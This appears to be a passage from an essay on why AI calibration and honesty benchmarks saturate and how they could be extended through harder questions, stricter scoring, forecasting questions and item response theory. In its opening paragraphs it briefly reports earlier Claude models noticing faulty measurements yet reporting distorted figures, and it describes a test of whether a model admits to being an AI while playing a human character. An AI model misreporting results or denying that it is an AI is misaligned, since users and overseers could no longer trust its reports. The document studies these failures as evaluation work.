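In one test, the model analysed data that contained a few faulty measurements. Existing code might handle these badly, for example by counting a broken measurement as zero, which distorts the average. Earlier models often noticed the problem but reported the resulting figure anyway. Opus 4.8 never reported a false figure and was the first Claude model to get a perfect score.

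Another test used small programs that Anthropic deliberately made misleading. A function might silently cap a number passed from another part of the program, so the model had to trace the value through several files instead of trusting a plausible name. Opus 4.8 got every case right, while Opus 4.7, the next best, was wrong 25% of the time.

In a third test, which dealt directly with overconfidence, a user asked the model for the exact command to run a tool that had not appeared in its training. In one version, the model could not look anything up, and the correct response was to admit that it didn't know. In the other, the user quoted a subtly wrong example from a teammate, and the model had tools to check it. Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on both, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7.

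Anthropic describes these tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations and says their short contexts make them a weaker guide to the long tasks where such failures are most likely. It also believes the tests differ significantly from the model's training data, which would make the model less likely to be relying on a learned cue. The card's descriptions don't say how many cases each test contained. A perfect score on 100 cases would still allow a failure rate of about 3%, and on 20 cases about 14%.

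The results were more mixed on tests that left more room for improvement. On four sets of factual questions, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers than any of the five other Claude models, mainly because it abstained more often. But its net scores were not significantly different from those of Opus 4.7, apparently because it gave up about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided. Someone who saw only the near-perfect score on the command-line test might have expected a much clearer improvement.

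The choice of grader also matters more near the ceiling. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A mistake that both the model and its grader overlook doesn't lower the score. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.8 grades work more leniently when told that Claude produced it and found no measurable bias, but that test doesn't show whether the grader and the model overlook the same mistakes.

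Claude Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published in July 2026, could at best tie with the model it replaced on the two tests with perfect scores, however much its judgement had improved. Another test checks whether Claude will admit to being an AI while playing a human character. Anthropic had already said that this test was mostly saturated and that it planned to add harder examples. Opus 4.8 told the truth in 97% of those cases and Mythos Preview in all of them.

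### What a near-perfect score is good for

A score near the ceiling can still be strong evidence of progress over an older model that failed often. Opus 4.7 gave wrong answers in 25% of the cases with misleading code. A model with that failure rate would get through even 20 such cases without a mistake only about 0.3% of the time, so the improvement in Opus 4.8 is very unlikely to be luck. Akhtar and colleagues note more generally that if a test is sound and covers the task well, near-perfect scores may mean that models have mastered the task.

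The score also puts an upper limit on how often the model fails in similar cases, which may be all that someone choosing a model for exactly that kind of work needs to know. Whether another model would do even better matters mostly to developers and researchers.

Developers can still use a saturated test to detect large regressions. If an update raised a model's failure rate from almost nothing to 5%, a test of 100 cases would show at least one failure more than 99% of the time. But if the update raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fivefold increase, the same test would probably show no failures.

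## How a saturated test can be extended or replaced

A saturated test of self-doubt becomes useful again if models start making mistakes on it or if researchers find a way to learn more from the existing answers.

### Harder questions

Adding harder questions to a saturated test restores the errors needed to measure self-doubt. But if the test makers chose those questions because models had answered them incorrectly, even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident.

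Hard questions usually take experts a long time to write. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a way to produce them mostly by machine. The test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a bridge opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li built it to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it, but its design is also useful when a test saturates.

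The questions form seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to very rare facts. For the harder tiers, a program takes people, places and institutions from public databases. Each question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For instance, a question goes into tier 4 if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. Tier 7 contains questions that even the sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does not answer correctly.

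Leading models are close to the ceiling on the first two tiers, but the best get only about 22% to 28% right on tier 7. On tier 6, GPT-5 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 67%. Li says the program can produce a new set of questions about different people and places within a few hours, which would also address the problem of leaked questions.

A test of rare facts should also saturate more slowly than a test of reasoning. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on Li's questions rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month when comparing models of the same size, a gain that could be chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the gain was about 2 points a month.

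Checking the questions takes most of the effort, and the few hours don't include it. "In what year was Putnam founded?" has no single answer because several places are called Putnam. Li found this kind of ambiguity in about 12% of the questions in the three rarest tiers that were drawn from Wikidata, a public database. When Li tried new types of facts, between a third and nearly half of the candidates failed a check against the web. Wrong official answers can also make a question look harder than it is. After Li corrected five answers in tier 7, all five questions dropped to tier 5, because models had already been giving the right answer.

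Sorting questions by which models fail them also brings back the selection problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro would look overconfident on tier 7 because that tier consists of its own failures. Sorting by a subject's Wikipedia page views would avoid this, though the tiers would be less exact. For 78 questions with the necessary data, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between page views and the share of models that knew the answer.

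As published, the test doesn't reward self-doubt, since "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, below Opus 4.6's 73.5%, and Li attributes such drops largely to newer models refusing to answer more often. But the grader records refusals separately, so researchers could rescore the same responses with a penalty for errors. This would leave plenty to measure, since models differ widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of refusing. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly on the three rarest tiers, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time, while Claude models averaged 11%.

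### Stricter scoring of the same questions

A model that almost always answers a question correctly may still get it wrong occasionally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, scores this inconsistency. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, with small changes of wording or image within each group.

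Each model answers every question six times. Its ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The strict score is the chance that it gets a whole group right when four of its six answers to each question are drawn at random, making sixteen answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that all four drawn are right is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are and 1/15 if four are. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the score for the group. A model that slips once in 24 answers therefore scores 96% on a single try but only 33% under the strict rule.

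| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% (±1.6) | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 80.5% (±6.4) |

These five models average about 97% on a single try and 86% under the strict rule. The gap between the first and last models grows more than fivefold, from 2.2 points to 11.9, but the margins of error grow too. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap grows from about 1.9 standard errors to about 3.0. The strict rule therefore separates these two models better, though by much less than the gap in points suggests. The three models in the middle are still too close to tell apart.

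Strict scoring also magnifies faults in the test. If 1% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model could still score 99% on a single try, but its strict score could fall to 96%, because one wrong official answer makes the model fail the whole group. Strict scoring also requires 3,264 answers from each model instead of 544. Raising the penalty for wrong answers requires fewer answers, but it only gives more weight to errors the test already detects.

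Humanity's First Exam measures reliability, not self-doubt, but Kelly and colleagues also had a model check wrong answers for hedging. It found hedging in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second model found less hedging, but the companies came in the same order. Kelly and colleagues didn't check right answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more in general. The exam also includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models failed, although most of the models tested came out later.

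Asking a model how likely it is to get all sixteen answers right could turn the strict rule into a test of confidence. The five best models fail about 14% of the time under the strict rule, compared with 3% on a single try, so stating the true rate instead of claiming certainty would improve the Brier score about twenty times as much. The model would also have to estimate how much its answers vary, which a single answer doesn't show.

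### Questions about the future

No model can memorise the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) applies this idea in KalshiBench, a test of 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions were settled in October or November 2025, after the knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested.

Forecasts also remain uncertain no matter how good models become. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even the best possible forecaster should be only 70% sure of it. Knowing more may change the probability, but it seldom makes the outcome certain.

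The models had to answer yes or no and give a percentage. The prompt told them to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
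| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |

The published expected calibration errors (ECE) are unreliable. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions and gave a figure below 50% only once. It evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a "no" with 90% confidence as a 90% chance of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have made the same mistake often, and Claude rarely. Much of Claude's apparent lead in calibration may therefore come from following the instructions. The average confidence in the table doesn't have this problem, because Nel counted both a 10% and a 90% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence.

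With 300 questions, accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 5-point range between the models could be due to chance. Claude's overconfidence is less than two standard errors from zero, while the other four models' is more than three. These standard errors may be too small, because all the questions were settled within 46 days and 83 of them were about sport, so a few surprises could have affected many answers together.

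AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters. The bots typically combine language models with news searches. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they scored −0.26, a difference from the professionals that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The four best individual forecasters were still human.

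The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems' results on this forecasting test are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It argues that the test isn't saturated, because models may surpass human performance.

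However, a test with room above the best score may still be unable to rank models. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt and compared them on about 300 questions. The best bot, which used GPT-5.1, scored 11.3 on average, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 15.5. The twelfth-place bot scored 5.9, but its interval reached 10.0, overlapping the best bot's.

A bot's calibration may also depend little on its language model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, adjusting bots' probabilities after the fact improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Another problem is that a forecaster can score well by copying a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than the market price they had been given, and that none reliably beat it. A program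 that only repeated the price would have outscored most of them. KalshiBench avoids this problem because its prompt contained only the question and its rules.

Forecasting tests are also hard to repeat. Researchers must wait for the outcomes, and by then newer models may have learned them. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models asked to pretend ignorance still had much better Brier scores than models that really didn't know. Developers therefore have to test each generation on new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones.

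As ordinary forecasting gets easier for AI, researchers may move to conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These questions leave more room for error but are harder to score, because only one of the two election results will happen.

A model can also be good at forecasting and bad at judging its own memory. Having sensible doubts about next month's election depends on understanding elections, while in the lighthouse example the model needed to notice that its memory of the year was weak. So a forecasting test can replace a saturated test of calibration about events, but only partly replace one about facts.

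### Choosing more informative questions

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A question is informative if a small change in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, compared with the randomness of a single answer. The slope of *p* with respect to *θ* is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of a single answer is also *p*(1 − *p*). Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, so it is

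[*p*(1 − *p*)]²/[*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*).

A question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right gives 0.25 units of information about the model's ability, while one at 98% gives only about 0.02. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.2 for a hundred questions at 50% and about 0.7 for a hundred at 98%. The difference in ability between a model that gets 98% of such questions right and one that gets 99% is also about 0.7. It would take nearly 1,300 questions at 98% to match the precision of a hundred at 50%.

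A well-calibrated model's expected Brier penalty is also *p*(1 − *p*), so the questions that are most informative about a model's ability are the ones where it should be most unsure whether its answer is right.

Test makers can use the theory to drop questions that add little. Kelly and colleagues used a version of it to choose 112 of their 544 questions for public release. Scores on this subset had a rank correlation of 0.97 with scores on the full test, partly because the full test includes the subset.

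The theory can also help find faulty questions. If strong models miss a question that weaker ones get right, the official answer may be wrong. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions on similar grounds. But large models may instead share a misconception that small ones never learned, and a test of self-doubt should keep questions that reveal it.

None of this creates new errors. If every model gets every question right, the theory can't tell them apart.

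### Learning from correct answers

Two models may both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether such differences can predict how the models will do on harder problems.

The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They treated a problem as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They had a language model compare each newer model's correct solutions to these problems, and only those, with solutions from older models of known ability. They used the comparisons to predict the newer model's ability, then checked the prediction against its ability on the remaining, harder problems, as measured with item response theory.

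The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26 for sixteen models from late 2025 and early 2026. A baseline that assumed every new model was as able as the average older one had an error of 1.37. Methods that scored each solution separately, or used features such as its length, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01, which were not significantly better than the baseline.

The comparisons worked best in coding, where they cut the error from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where they cut it from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. The method also worked for six closed coding models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though their reasoning was hidden.

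The method failed on a new kind of model. In mathematics, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability, roughly four to six times its typical error. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge only about halved the squared error. A method that depends on past models is least reliable when new models differ greatly from them, which is also when developers most need to know what a new model can do.

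The method predicts ability, not self-doubt. A model that solves one problem neatly may still be overconfident on the next. Even when every answer is correct, researchers could look for doubt by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often its repeated answers agree. But a model that confidently repeats the same mistake every time would also pass this test.

### Questions at each model's own limit

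Researchers can give each model questions that it has about an even chance of getting right, instead of giving all models the same questions. An adaptive test does this by making the next question harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. In Li's test, researchers might use tier 6 for GPT-5 and an easier tier for a smaller model.

A saturated test can be replaced with one that gives each model questions it answers correctly about half the time. This suits self-doubt because every model gets questions it may answer wrongly. A model that always claims certainty will be overconfident by about 50 percentage points, however much it knows. More knowledge alone can improve a model's calibration score on a fixed test, but not on this one, because a more knowledgeable model gets harder questions. The difficulty doesn't have to be matched exactly. If *p* is the share of questions a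 model answers correctly, the variance in its correctness, *p*(1 − *p*), is at most 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and is still 0.21 when *p* is 70%.

Researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from evidence other than the tested model's own answers, such as page views or the results of other models. Selecting questions based on which ones the model got right or wrong would bias its measured confidence again.

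Comparing models becomes harder because they no longer answer the same questions. Suppose one model has a calibration error of 0.10 on obscure chemistry and another has 0.08 on general trivia. The second model may be better at judging its own answers, or gaps in knowledge may be easier to recognize in trivia. Their accuracy can't show which explanation is right, because the test keeps it near 50% for both.

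Item response theory can partly solve this for ability. If the sets of questions overlap, the shared questions can be used to place all the models on a single scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* does something similar by keeping the difficulty of each problem fixed from one half-year to the next. But a model's place on that scale doesn't measure its calibration. A safer compromise is to give every model the same wide range of questions and report calibration separately for each level of difficulty. This wastes many questions, since testers learn nothing new about the strongest models' limits from the easy ones and the weakest models can't handle the hard ones, but it allows all the models to be compared on the same questions.

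### Matching the remedy to the cause

How to extend or replace a saturated test depends on why it has stopped measuring improvement. Stricter scoring won't help a developer who suspects that the questions have leaked and therefore needs new ones.

| Remedy | Too few errors | Wrong official answers | Leaked questions | Rare confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions from experts | Brings errors back | Worse if models' failures decide which questions stay | Helps until the new ones leak | Little help |
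| Regenerated questions on rare facts | Brings errors back | Worse without careful checking | Helps with each new set | Helps by supplying many questions |
| Stricter scoring | Magnifies remaining errors | Magnifies these too | No help | Some help from repeated answers |
| Questions about the future | Keeps outcomes uncertain | Helps if the rules for settling them are clear | Helps while outcomes are unknown | Little help, since outcomes take time |
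| Item response theory | Gets more from fewer questions | Can flag suspicious ones | No help | No help |
| Comparing correct solutions | Estimates ability without errors, but not self-doubt | No help | No help | No help |
| Questions at each model's limit | Brings errors back for every model | No help | No help unless the questions are new | Little help |
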